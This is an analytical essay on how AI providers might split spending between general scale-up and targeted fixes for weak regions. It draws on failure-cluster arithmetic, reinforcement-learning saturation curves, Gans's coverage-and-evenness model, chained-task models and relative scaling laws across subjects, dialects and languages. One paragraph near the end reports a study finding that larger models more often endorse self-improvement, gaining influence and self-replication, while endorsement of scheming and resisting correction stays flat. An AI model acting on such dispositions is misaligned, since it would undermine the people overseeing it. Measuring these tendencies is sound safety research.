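With targeted fixes, each further improvement takes more effort for a simpler reason, which is that a sensible provider starts with the failures that matter most. Suppose a system has 1,000 failure clusters, each of which takes one unit of effort to fix. Each cluster's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the most common cluster causes twice as many failures as the second and three times as many as the third.

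| Clusters, most common first | Share of all failures | Cost | Cost per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 39% | 10 | 0.26 |
| 11–100 | 30% | 90 | 3.0 |
| 101–1,000 | 31% | 900 | 29 |

Each fix takes the same effort, but the effort needed to remove a given number of failures rises more than a hundredfold. Halving the failures takes 24 fixes, and halving the remainder takes another 130.

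Each further improvement costs more because the provider fixes the most common clusters first. If it fixed clusters in random order, each fix would remove 0.1% of failures on average, so costs would rise in a straight line, but halving the failures would take about 500 fixes. Costs would also rise in a straight line if all clusters were equally common. Starting with the most common clusters helps much less when the frequencies are less skewed. If they were proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the rank, the first 10 clusters would hold only about 8% of failures.

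In conventional software, some faults cause failures far more often than others. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM studied faults in nine of the company's large products, using records from many customers. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation on average, while only around 2% would each cause one more than once in 50 years. A fault in the 2% therefore caused failures at least 100 times as often as one in the rarest third. A company that fixed faults as it found them would have spent much of its effort on problems that almost no customer would encounter.

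Adams's data are some of the best evidence for the general pattern, but AI failures may be distributed differently. A programmer can often remove a software fault by changing a few lines. Failure clusters in a language model have less clear boundaries, and training on one cluster may improve or worsen performance on similar ones. It is also probably optimistic to assume that every cluster takes the same effort to fix. If the provider needs 20 failures from a cluster to recognise it, it would have to look through about 150 failures for the most common cluster in the example and about 150,000 for the rarest.

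### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy has proposed a different rule of thumb for how much work reliability takes. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress from a working demonstration to a dependable product as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. Karpathy claimed that "every single nine is the same amount of work", as quoted in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, an online discussion of the interview.

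If e is the error rate and w is the work per nine, Karpathy's rule gives a total cost of

w · log₁₀(1/e).

Going from 90% to 99% removes 9 percentage points of error. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same work and removes 0.9 points, so each point costs ten times as much. The cost is convex, but it rises much more slowly than a scaling law would suggest:

| | Half the original level | A quarter | An eighth |
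|---|---|---|---|
| Equal work per nine: nines of work | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 ranked clusters: clusters fixed | 24 | 154 | 393 |
| Scaling law with α = 0.1: multiple of original compute | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 billion |

The rows use different units, and the scaling law concerns reducible loss while the other two concern errors, so only the growth along each row can be compared. Under Karpathy's rule, every halving takes the same effort. In the ranked example, the second halving takes more than five times as much effort as the first, and under the scaling law it takes about a thousand times as much.

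Karpathy was recalling his five years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, during which, he said, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines". His account is a recollection, not a measurement. The team's tools and models presumably improved over those years. If so, each nine may have taken equal work only because better methods offset the rising difficulty.

### Saturation in reinforcement learning

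For reinforcement learning there are measured curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to find out how performance responds to extra training. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised mathematics problems that a program could grade. Khatri and colleagues tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training and described its pass rate R, the share of attempts that were correct, by the formula

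R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The study's best recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. In the study's longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

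Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.21, with a ceiling of 0.61 and B equal to 1. The first 20 percentage points of improvement take C_mid of compute. The next 10 take another 2 C_mid, and the 6 after that take 6 C_mid more. On average, each point in the last group takes 20 times as much compute as each point in the first.

A better recipe can raise the ceiling, A. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A provider that kept the less precise version could not have reached 0.53, however much it spent on training. Other changes mainly affected speed. Reducing the time chips sat idle, for example, got the model to nearly the same ceiling with less compute. Khatri and colleagues also warn that a recipe that looks better on a small budget may turn out worse on a large one, so a provider that compares fixes after a short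 trial may pick the wrong fix.

The compute needed for further improvement also depends on the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, notes that a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. General scale-up can therefore reduce the compute needed for a targeted gain, though the larger model also cost more to pretrain.

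It is less certain whether providers reach the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) finds that the plateau typically appears late, after most training runs with limited compute have ended. Several research groups therefore use a simpler formula, in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If ten times the compute adds 5 percentage points, the next 5 points take another tenfold increase. Each further point still takes more compute than the last, but this formula has no ceiling.

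Both formulas fitted the observed part of the curves almost perfectly, so a provider can't choose between them by fit alone. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning. A provider can therefore forecast the effect of its next doubling of compute on mathematics fairly well. A forecast for ten times the compute is closer to a guess, because the logarithmic formula must eventually fail (a pass rate can't exceed 100%) and can't be used to predict when that will happen.

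### When the next improvement is cheaper

The start of a targeted fix is often the most expensive part, so costs don't always rise with each improvement. The provider first needs a dataset or a *grader*, a program or procedure that decides whether an answer is right. Kruer argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that specifying a task rigorously can cost far more than doing it. In chip design, he says, there are typically about three specification and validation engineers for each design engineer. He offers the ratio as anecdotal, but the same problem could plausibly arise in any subject where experts rarely write down exactly what counts as a good answer.

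Once built, a grader may serve many clusters. In the ranked example, the 900 rarest clusters cost 900 units to fix one by one. If a grader costing 100 units covered all of them and cut the cost of each fix to 0.1 units, the total would drop to 190 units, and each percentage point of failures removed would cost about 6 units instead of 29. One grader would rarely cover so much, but even a narrower one changes the decision. A provider has to compare whole programmes of fixes, because the first fix with the grader costs 100.1 units, compared with 1 unit without it, and a provider that judged each fix separately would never build the grader.

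A model can also learn little from problems it almost always fails or almost always solves. Khatri and colleagues' model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training procedure rewards an attempt according to how far its grade exceeds the average of the 16. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, only about 1.6% of problems produce at least one success. At 1% the figure is 15%, and at 5% it is 56%. Early progress therefore makes further progress easier. The reverse happens near the top, because the model also learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts succeed. When it gets 99% of attempts right, it learns from only 15% of problems.

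In Khatri and colleagues' formula, returns to compute increase at first only if B is greater than 1. If B is 2, for instance, each equal step through the first quarter of the possible gain takes less compute than the one before, and each later step takes more. This can be hard to see on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, where every such curve looks S-shaped. A provider that stops a small trial while returns are still increasing may wrongly conclude that a weak region would take too much compute to fix.

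AI-generated data can make fixes cheaper over time. A stronger model can write practice problems, solve them and help check the answers, which the provider would otherwise pay people to do. This shifts the cost curve for fixes much as better methods shift the curve for pretraining. To offset the convexity in the ranked example completely, the price of a fix would have to fall as fast as the frequency of the clusters, so the 100th fix would have to cost a tenth as much as the 10th. If prices fell threefold a year, the rate estimated for pretraining, that would take about two years. The rate for fixes may well be different and probably varies by subject, since a model's own solutions are much easier to check in mathematics than in law. A provider that expects prices to fall quickly has a reason to postpone fixing its rarest clusters, though users would still face those failures in the meantime.

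## How to divide a budget between coverage and evenness

Since both coverage and evenness get more expensive the further a provider goes, the cheapest way to reduce error is usually to buy some of each. The provider should shift money between them until the last dollar removes as much error in one as in the other. Gans describes this as a choice of coverage λ and evenness r at a cost C(λ, r), which rises with each and is convex in each. Because he defines r as 1 − CV, users' mean error becomes

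(1 + (1 − r)²)/(6λ).

Gans does not specify the cost function, so calculating budget shares from his model requires supplying costs. But the formula for mean error is enough to calculate how much coverage a gain in evenness can replace.

### The exchange rate between evenness and coverage

A small increase in r lowers mean error by (1 − r)/(3λ) per unit of r. A small increase in λ lowers it by (1 + (1 − r)²)/(6λ²) per unit of λ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the amount of coverage that would do as much good as one unit of evenness:

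2(1 − r)λ/(1 + (1 − r)²).

If the known points lie at random, r is 0 and this equals λ. With 100 known points per unit of length, raising r by 0.01 helps about as much as adding one point. With 1,000, it helps about as much as adding ten. Gans concludes that as a system grows, closing its remaining holes becomes more valuable relative to adding coverage.

That conclusion depends on counting coverage in points. Adding one point to 100 or ten points to 1,000 is a 1% increase either way. If coverage is measured in percentages, or in doublings, the exchange rate is 2(1 − r)/(1 + (1 − r)²), which does not contain λ. A given gain in evenness therefore replaces the same percentage of coverage in a small system as in a large one. The budget needed to raise coverage by that percentage may change with the system's size.

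The best r would be the same at any size if every doubling of coverage cost the same. But if each new point cost the same, doubling from 1,000 points would cost ten times as much as doubling from 100, so a growing provider should buy more evenness. Convex costs strengthen this effect. Gans's conclusion does follow from his assumptions, but it depends on the cost of coverage, not on the exchange rate alone.

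It also requires that the resources needed for evenness don't grow at the same pace as those needed for coverage. A larger system has more known points to space out, and its remaining failure clusters may be rarer and harder to find. If bringing a system to a given r always took a fixed fraction of the resources used for its coverage, and those resources followed a power law, the best r would again be the same at every budget.

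### Working out a division

Let coverage cost S = aλ^γ, where a is a constant and γ determines how steeply the cost rises, and let evenness cost a separate amount K(r). A 1% increase in coverage then costs about γ% of S. At the best division, a little more evenness costs exactly as much as the coverage it replaces:

K′(r) = γS · 2(1 − r)/(1 + (1 − r)²).

K′(r) is the marginal cost of evenness, that is, how fast K rises with r. As an example, let γ be 2, so that doubling coverage quadruples its cost, and let K(r) = 5r². The results are a calculation from Gans's model with invented costs, not an estimate for any real provider:

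| Spending on coverage | Spending on evenness | Best r | Evenness as a share of the budget | Mean error compared with spending everything on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 16% | 10% lower |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.79 | 24% | 40% lower |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.98 | 5% | 49% lower |

The best r rises with the budget, as Gans expects, but the share of the budget that goes to evenness rises and then falls. It peaks at about 29%, when the provider spends about 4 on coverage. Beyond that, little unevenness is left to remove, since perfect evenness would cost only 5, while spending on coverage has no upper limit. A large provider can therefore be right to spend most of its budget on scale, even if it rightly cares a great deal about weak regions.

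The peak rises from 17% when γ is 1 to 67% when γ is 10. If mean error fell with training compute as reducible loss does, γ would be 1/α, or 10 for the exponent of 0.1 used in the previous section. This is only a rough estimate because loss is an imperfect guide to users' errors, but it suggests that a provider with steep scaling costs could sensibly spend most of a modest budget on fixes. Even then, the share for evenness would be only about 5% once spending on coverage reached 100.

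Start-up costs matter most to small providers. Suppose a provider has to spend 0.2 on finding failures and building a grader before it can fix anything. That would cancel the whole benefit for the provider in the first row, which would do about as well by putting everything into coverage. It would barely affect the other two.

The example probably understates what large providers need to spend on evenness. In Gans's model the line of tasks never changes, so a provider can finish evening it out. In practice, users bring new kinds of work to a system as it improves, and the provider may have to spend on evenness again in each new area.

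### The most that evenness can achieve

Perfectly even spacing halves the mean error of random scatter, so improving evenness can help at most as much as doubling coverage. Most of this benefit comes early. Reaching r = 0.5 is equivalent to multiplying coverage by 1.6, and reaching r = 0.8 is equivalent to multiplying it by 1.92.

The ceiling is higher when large errors do disproportionate harm. If harm grows with the square of the local error variance (the expected squared error at the user's task), Gans finds that the average harm is proportional to

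(1 + CV²)(1 + 2CV²)/λ².

He derives this for gaps that follow a gamma distribution, a standard family that ranges from random scatter to perfectly even spacing. Perfect evenness cuts the harm to a sixth. Since harm falls with the square of coverage (λ), coverage would have to rise to √6, or about 2.45, times its original level to do the same. If harm grew with the cube of the local error variance, the multiple would be about 2.9. So in this model, even users who greatly fear large errors would prefer tripling coverage to making it perfectly even.

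All of these ceilings assume that the system starts at least as even as random scatter, though Gans suggests allowing a negative r for systems that are less even. For such a system with a CV of 2, perfect evenness would be worth five times the coverage. In the earlier example, where 90 of 100 known points fell within a quarter of the line, it would be worth about 11 times. Nobody has measured CV for a commercial system, but Bhatia's puzzle solver suggests that some systems start far below r = 0.

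### Substitutes or complements

Coverage and evenness are substitutes in reducing mean error. A small increase in evenness, r, reduces error by (1 − r)/(3λ) per unit of r, and this benefit shrinks as coverage, λ, grows because there is less error left to remove. The derivative of the benefit with respect to λ is −(1 − r)/(3λ²). The percentage of error removed stays the same, so if a provider's usage grew in proportion to its coverage, each fix would still prevent as many errors in total.

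The relationship can reverse when users decide whether to use the system at all. Gans considers a user who can't tell in advance which answers are unreliable and so has to use the system for everything or for nothing. The value of using it is 1 − (mean error)/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is high when a correct answer is worth much more than doing without the system, or when mistakes are cheap to put right. Doing without is worth 0, so the user adopts the system when mean error is at most q, which is the same as

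3λq ≥ (1 + CV²)/2.

Take a system with λ = 2 and r = 0. One project would raise λ to 3, and another would raise r to 0.5:

| | Mean error | Value to a user with q = 0.1 | Value to a user with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0.167 | 0 | 0.17 |
| More coverage | 0.111 | 0 | 0.44 |
| More evenness | 0.104 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.069 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

The two projects are complements for the less tolerant user, who gains nothing from either one alone. The more tolerant user would use the system anyway, so for this user they are substitutes. Extra coverage is worth 0.28 to this user before evenness improves and 0.17 afterward.

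A provider with many customers has both kinds. If tolerances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Gans's formulas imply that coverage and evenness are complements for users as a group until about 63% of them have adopted the system, and substitutes after that. Early in a product's life, each improvement brings more people close to the threshold, where the next improvement can lead them to adopt it. Later, most of the benefit goes to people who already use it. The percentage depends on how tolerances are distributed, which a provider would have to learn from its own market.

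Organisations may adopt a system too early, because the person who buys it often judges it by a benchmark. If the benchmark counts every gap once, the buyer will adopt when 6λq reaches 1, but Gans shows that employees who rely on the system blindly benefit only when 6λq reaches 1 + CV². With random scatter, that second threshold is 2, so when 6λq is between 1 and 2 the organisation pays for a system that makes its employees worse off. Better spacing could make the system worth using in that range without changing the buyer's benchmark.

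### Telling users where the system is unreliable

A provider can warn users about errors instead of removing them, which Gans calls calibration. For example, a system can estimate its risk of error from the probabilities it assigns to its answers or from whether repeated attempts agree. The provider then adjusts these estimates until stated confidence matches measured accuracy. When confidence is low, the provider can have the system abstain, pass the task to a person or ask a clarifying question.

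The table applies Gans's formulas to users with and without a perfect signal. A user with the signal sees the expected error of each task and declines the task if that error exceeds q. A value of 1 represents a flawless answer. The quantity 3λq combines coverage with tolerance, and when it equals 1, a user without a signal is just willing to use a randomly spaced system.

| 3λq | Random spacing, no signal | Random spacing, perfect signal | Even spacing, no signal | Even spacing, perfect signal |
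|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At 3λq = 1, the signal raises the value of a randomly spaced system from 0 to 0.34, with the user accepting about 62% of tasks. Perfect evenness would add 0.50 without the signal but only 0.16 with it, because the signal already lets the user avoid the worst errors. The signal therefore removes about two thirds of the gain from fixes. At 3λq = 0.5, fixes alone achieve nothing, but the signal makes the system usable.

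A signal affects the return on coverage in a similar way. The two are complements below the adoption threshold and substitutes above it. Doubling coverage from 3λq = 0.5 to 1 adds nothing without the signal and 0.16 with it. Doubling coverage again adds 0.50 without the signal and 0.22 with it.

Signals are most useful when a system is almost good enough to trust. At 3λq = 2, a perfect signal adds only 0.05 to the value of a randomly spaced system. If users had to check every task themselves to get this information, checking would be worthwhile only if each check cost less than 5% of the value of a flawless answer.

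Real warning signals are noisy, and they may fail exactly where users need them. Bhatia's puzzle solver assigned near-certainty to its mistaken opening moves, so its confidence would not have warned users of the errors. The provider would have needed to fix the solver or add an outside check, such as a program that tests whether each move is legal and makes progress.

Declining a task also leaves it undone. Gans values that outcome at zero, which is reasonable if the user can easily do the work another way. A customer who bought the system to handle the whole job would gain less from a warning and more from a fix.

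### When a job has many steps

Mean error counts each task separately, but many jobs succeed only if every step does. Kremer (1993) modelled such jobs in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, mistakes are independent and expected output is proportional to the product of the tasks' success rates.

Suppose a job has nine steps that an AI system gets right 99% of the time and one that it gets right 80% of the time. The whole job succeeds 0.99⁹ × 0.8, or 73%, of the time. Halving the weak step's failure rate raises this to 82%, while halving the failure rates of all nine strong steps raises it to only 76%. Doing both gives 86%.

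Here the two improvements are complements. Improving the nine strong steps adds 3.4 percentage points before the fix and 3.8 after it, because a better step is worth more when the rest of the job is more likely to succeed. In Kremer's production function, the return to quality in one task generally rises with quality in the others, though the effect is small in this example.

Chaining strengthens the case for fixing weak regions only modestly. If the ten steps were separate tasks, the fix would raise the average success rate by 1 point and the improvement to the nine strong steps would raise it by 0.45. Chaining makes both gains about eight or nine times as large, but the fix's advantage grows only from 2.2 times to 2.7 times. The main lesson is that reliability of every kind matters more in long jobs. Improving the strong steps still helps when success rates multiply. It would achieve nothing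 if the job were literally only as strong as its weakest link, a comparison used in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development.

Long jobs also expose more users to weak regions. Someone with 2% of their tasks in a weak region will encounter at least one such task in 18% of ten-step jobs, if steps come independently from the same mix. But the general scale-up can still help this user more than the targeted fix. The hypothetical system introduced at the start fails on 5% of strong-region tasks and 40% of weak-region ones, so it would complete 56% of this user's ten-step jobs now. That would rise to 63% after the general scale-up and 58% after the targeted fix.

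The position of a weak step can matter more. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers perform tasks in sequence and can discard a failed item before the next task. Suppose there are ten steps that cost one unit each, and only one ever fails, 20% of the time. If that step comes first, a finished job costs 10.25 units on average. If it comes last, each failure wastes all the earlier work, and the average rises to 12.5 units. Halving the step's failure rate saves 0.14 units if it comes first and 1.39 if it comes last, ten times as much.

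### What people can do about a weak step

A user may not need the provider to fix a weak step if a person can do that step instead. In the ten-step job, a person who got the weak step right 99% of the time would raise overall success to 90%, compared with 82% from halving the system's failures. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automating some tasks leaves workers more time for the others, which they then do better. The provider's fix should therefore be compared with the work of a person who can concentrate on the weak step, and its main benefit may be to save that person's time.

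But handing work back and forth also takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can let AI do several consecutive steps and have a worker check only the final result. If the result fails the check, the AI repeats all of those steps. In one example, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. A worker would need 25 units of time to do the first step by hand and 6 to do the second, while checking the third takes 4 units per attempt.

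If each step is judged separately, the worker should do the first two and leave the third to AI, which takes 35.4 units of the worker's time in total. Letting AI do all three takes 15.6 units, even though only 26% of attempts succeed. AI gets the weak step too because interrupting the run would take more of the worker's time than the extra failures do.

A provider that assesses each weak region in isolation could therefore easily reject a fix that would save its customers a lot of time. Suppose the provider raised the success rate of the weak step from 30% to 60%. If the worker had to check that step separately, at 3.5 units per attempt, the fix would save less than 0.2 units compared with doing the step by hand. In the three-step run, the same fix halves the total to 7.8 units.

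Demirer and colleagues also show that the return on better general-purpose AI can be uneven. They let AI succeed at a step with probability α^d, where α is the quality of the AI and d is the difficulty of the step. Another of their examples has a hard step with d = 11 and an easy one with d = 1. The table shows the worker's time at different levels of α, and how that time would change if the provider halved the difficulty of the hard step, an addition to their example:

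| AI quality α | Time before the fix | Time after the fix | Time saved by the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

At α = 0.7, the hard step is too unreliable to leave to AI even after the fix, so the fix has no effect. By α = 0.9, the fix makes it worthwhile to let AI do both steps in one run. As α approaches 1, AI would manage the hard step without the fix, which loses its value. General improvement and the fix are complements at first and substitutes later, much as they are around Gans's adoption threshold, so a provider could fix a region too early or too late.

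The model's assumptions favour AI: the final check always catches a failure, and a failed attempt wastes only the time spent on prompting and checking. Still, its main prediction has some support. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in different occupations with data on how people use Claude, and found that AI was more likely to perform a given kind of step in workflows where it also performed the neighbouring steps. This is consistent with firms having AI do several steps in a row, though neighbouring steps may also share features that make them suitable for AI.

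The best way to divide the budget also depends on whether people and AI can combine their abilities within a single problem. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) model problems that require two kinds of knowledge, one where AI is better than people and one where it is worse. In some workplaces, a person and an AI can each contribute the part they know, while in others one of them has to solve the whole problem.

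To see what this means for a provider, suppose a person can handle 50% of problems in the AI's strong dimension and 60% in its weak one, while the AI can handle 80% and 40%. If difficulty is uniform and independent across the two dimensions, their model gives these success rates:

| | AI alone | Person and AI, where one must solve the whole problem | Person and AI, combining parts |
|---|---|---|---|
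| Now | 32% | 42% | 48% |
| AI's strong dimension improves from 80% to 90% | 36% | 46% | 54% |
| AI's weak dimension improves from 40% to 50% | 40% | 45% | 48% |

An AI working alone gains twice as much from the improvement in its weak dimension. A team that can combine parts solves no additional problems, because the person already covered that weakness better than the improved AI does, but the fix can still save the person time. Ide and Talamàs find that total economic output rises whichever dimension improves, since some AI always works alone.

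The paper studies the effect on wages. When people and AI work together, improving AI's strong dimension generally raises labour income. Improving its weak dimension lowers labour income if each can solve part of a problem, because the AI then needs a person's help less often. If one of them has to solve the whole problem, improving the weak dimension can raise or lower labour income. Labour income rises if AI is far enough ahead in its strong dimension.

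The result gives providers a reason to look at how their customers work before choosing what to fix. A company that sells agents that work unsupervised should spend more on evenness than one that sells an assistant to experts, at least when those experts are good at what the assistant does badly.

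## What general scale-up does to weak regions

The examples so far have mostly assumed that general scale-up cuts every error rate by the same fraction, but real models may not behave that way. If scale-up helps weak regions most, a provider can save money by waiting for its next model, but if it helps them least, they will account for a rising share of the remaining failures. In Gans's model, randomly scattered points keep the same CV however many there are. That result follows from his assumption about where new points land, and only experiments can show what happens in real models.

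### Gaps, ratios and rankings

The hypothetical system from the start, whose average user brings a tenth of their tasks to the weak region, might change in several ways as its model grows:

| | Strong region's error | Weak region's error | Gap in percentage points | Weak error ÷ strong error | Weak region's share of the average user's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 40% | 35 | 8 | 47% |
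| Both improve in proportion | 2.5% | 20% | 17.5 | 8 | 47% |
| Strong region improves more | 1% | 20% | 19 | 20 | 69% |
| Weak region improves more | 4% | 10% | 6 | 2.5 | 22% |

If the strong region improves more, the absolute gap falls from 35 points to 19 while the ratio of the error rates rises from 8 to 20, so someone could truthfully report that the system had become either more even or less even. A user deciding whether to bring a task to the weak region should look at the absolute numbers. A provider looking for the remaining errors needs the ratio and the exposure, because the two together determine where those errors are.

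A provider with several weak regions also has to consider that their ranking can change as a model grows. Two regions can swap places even if both improve, so the one that looks worst today may not be the worst in the next model.

None of these measures has a natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, and a large increase can reflect a small one. A gap that has halved on one scale therefore may not have halved on another.

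### Measuring how gaps change with compute

Scaling laws usually describe the average loss on a mixture of texts, which can hide a region that is falling behind. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) instead fitted curves to the differences in loss between regions. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. At each budget, they varied model size and the amount of text to find the best combination, so that a badly chosen size would not distort the comparison.

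They assume that the loss in any region falls as a power of compute F:

E(F) = αF^(−β).

Dividing the loss in one region by the loss in a baseline region gives another power law,

G(F) = γF^(Δβ),

where γ is the ratio of the two α's and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the region's. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and its slope is Δβ. A negative slope means that the region is catching up. With Δβ at −0.05, for instance, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the ratio by about 11%. Held and colleagues interpret a slope only if its sign passes a significance test.

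Their clearest case of catching up comes from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The baseline is STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and the table shows how far the other subjects were behind it at the smallest and largest budgets:

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (openly licensed text) | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
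| DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages) | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → level |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic rephrasings) | 21% → 4% | 9% → level | 8% → level |

The humanities gained the most from the extra compute, even though nobody had directed it at them. The mix of training text also affected how fast they improved. Held and colleagues note that web pages contain little good legal and philosophical material, which may be why the humanities remained 12% behind on the filtered web data.

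The curves are better evidence of the direction of change than of where it ends. On Nemotron-CC, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 for STEM and from 3.16 to 1.61 for the humanities. If both trends continued, the humanities loss would fall below the STEM loss at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations and be roughly half of it by 10²⁶, which is hard to believe.

### English dialects and risk behaviours

Held and colleagues compared the loss on written English from ten countries and regions with the loss on US English. Every variety improved with compute, but they did not all converge. For each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English improved by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points relative to US English, Singaporean English stayed about level, and Nigerian and Sri Lankan English worsened by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

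Those changes are small. Even at 0.9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a millionfold increase would add only about five points to the gap. But they should worry a provider that hopes to wait for scale to close the gaps, because the varieties that fell behind tended to come from places with few English speakers online when researchers compiled the texts. The correlation between the slopes and these populations was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training data. The size of the initial gap had no clear relation to population, so a provider could not have identified the varieties that would fall behind by looking at one small model.

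The ranking was unstable as well. On the filtered web data, Canadian and Sri Lankan English swapped places at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Part of the divergence could come from the method, because the fitted formula has no floor, meaning a lowest achievable loss. Suppose the floor is 0.5 for one variety and 0.6 for another, and the model's loss is 0.5 above the floor on both. The second variety's loss is then 10% higher. If the model halves its distance from the floor on both, the difference grows to 13%, although it has learned the two equally well. But different floors would not obviously explain the correlation with population, so the training data probably matter too.

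Held and colleagues also tested the effects of model size and amount of text separately. When they enlarged the model and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps between varieties widened or narrowed much as before. Giving a model of fixed size more text improved all varieties at similar rates, so the relative gaps barely changed. The effect of scale-up on evenness may therefore depend on whether the provider enlarges the model or adds text, though the fixed-size model in this test had only 40 million parameters.

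When a test measures risky behaviour, a higher score is a worse result. Held and colleagues used 154 sets of questions written by AI for Anthropic and measured how much probability models assigned to the risky answers. With more compute, models became more likely to endorse self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. Endorsement of scheming and of resisting correction stayed flat or fell, by at most 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A provider could read this as a reason to concentrate on the risks that grow. However, these results are weak evidence about commercial agents, which are much larger, go through post-training and take actions rather than rate statements.

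### Languages that share a model

General scale-up may improve some languages more than others because the amount of text available differs so much between them. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, tested in 48 languages. When models were trained on one language at a time, the scaling curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili were nearly parallel, so none of the six seems inherently slower to improve. But Hindi and Swahili ran short of text, so the larger runs repeated the same material many times and gained less from it.

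A shared model can get around this shortage if training on one language improves its performance in another. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a model trained equally on two. A pair of languages scores zero if the two-language model needs exactly twice as much text in total to reach the same loss. The score is positive if it needs less (the added language helped) and negative if it needs more (the added language interfered). The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 grid of languages.

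English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also helped each other. Pairs that share a writing system did considerably better, with an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Both averages are negative, so at the size tested, 2 billion parameters, a typical pair interfered with each other more than they helped. Urdu and Pashto showed interference with every other language. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A.

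English performance suffered the most from sharing a model, because English data helps other languages more than their data helps English. For a given amount of compute, a shared model can therefore narrow the gap between languages partly by lowering performance in the strongest one.

A larger model eases the competition. Longpre and colleagues describe the loss in a language by

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β,

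where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the floor, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Going from K languages to 4K with N and D unchanged thus raises the part of the loss due to limited model size by about 16% and lowers the part due to limited text by about 5%.

To add those languages without harming the existing ones, a provider would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which would take 3.84 times the compute. Four separate models, each covering K languages, would take four times the original compute, so a single shared model saves only about 4%. It also needs 32% less text per language. For a language with little written material, that saving matters more, and more compute alone could not replace it. The calculation assumes equal amounts of text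 in every language and ignores repetition, so it probably makes expansion look easier than it is for the smallest languages.

The amount of training text doesn't fully explain how well a model translates into a given language. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) describes models that seemed better at translating English into German than into French, although the original training set had twice as many English–French pairs. Its scaling curves also differed by subject and by language direction, and the paper warns against using curves fitted to small models to predict large ones.

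### A common factor behind benchmark scores

The best argument that scale evens out a model's abilities may be that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across the benchmarks Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so Epoch AI calls it general capability. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and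 the highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components were no larger than expected from noise.

Half of the variation lies outside the common factor, although little of it forms a clear pattern. The correlations may be too high. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark covering many years of models will correlate with almost any other, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at nearly everything. The component analysis also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

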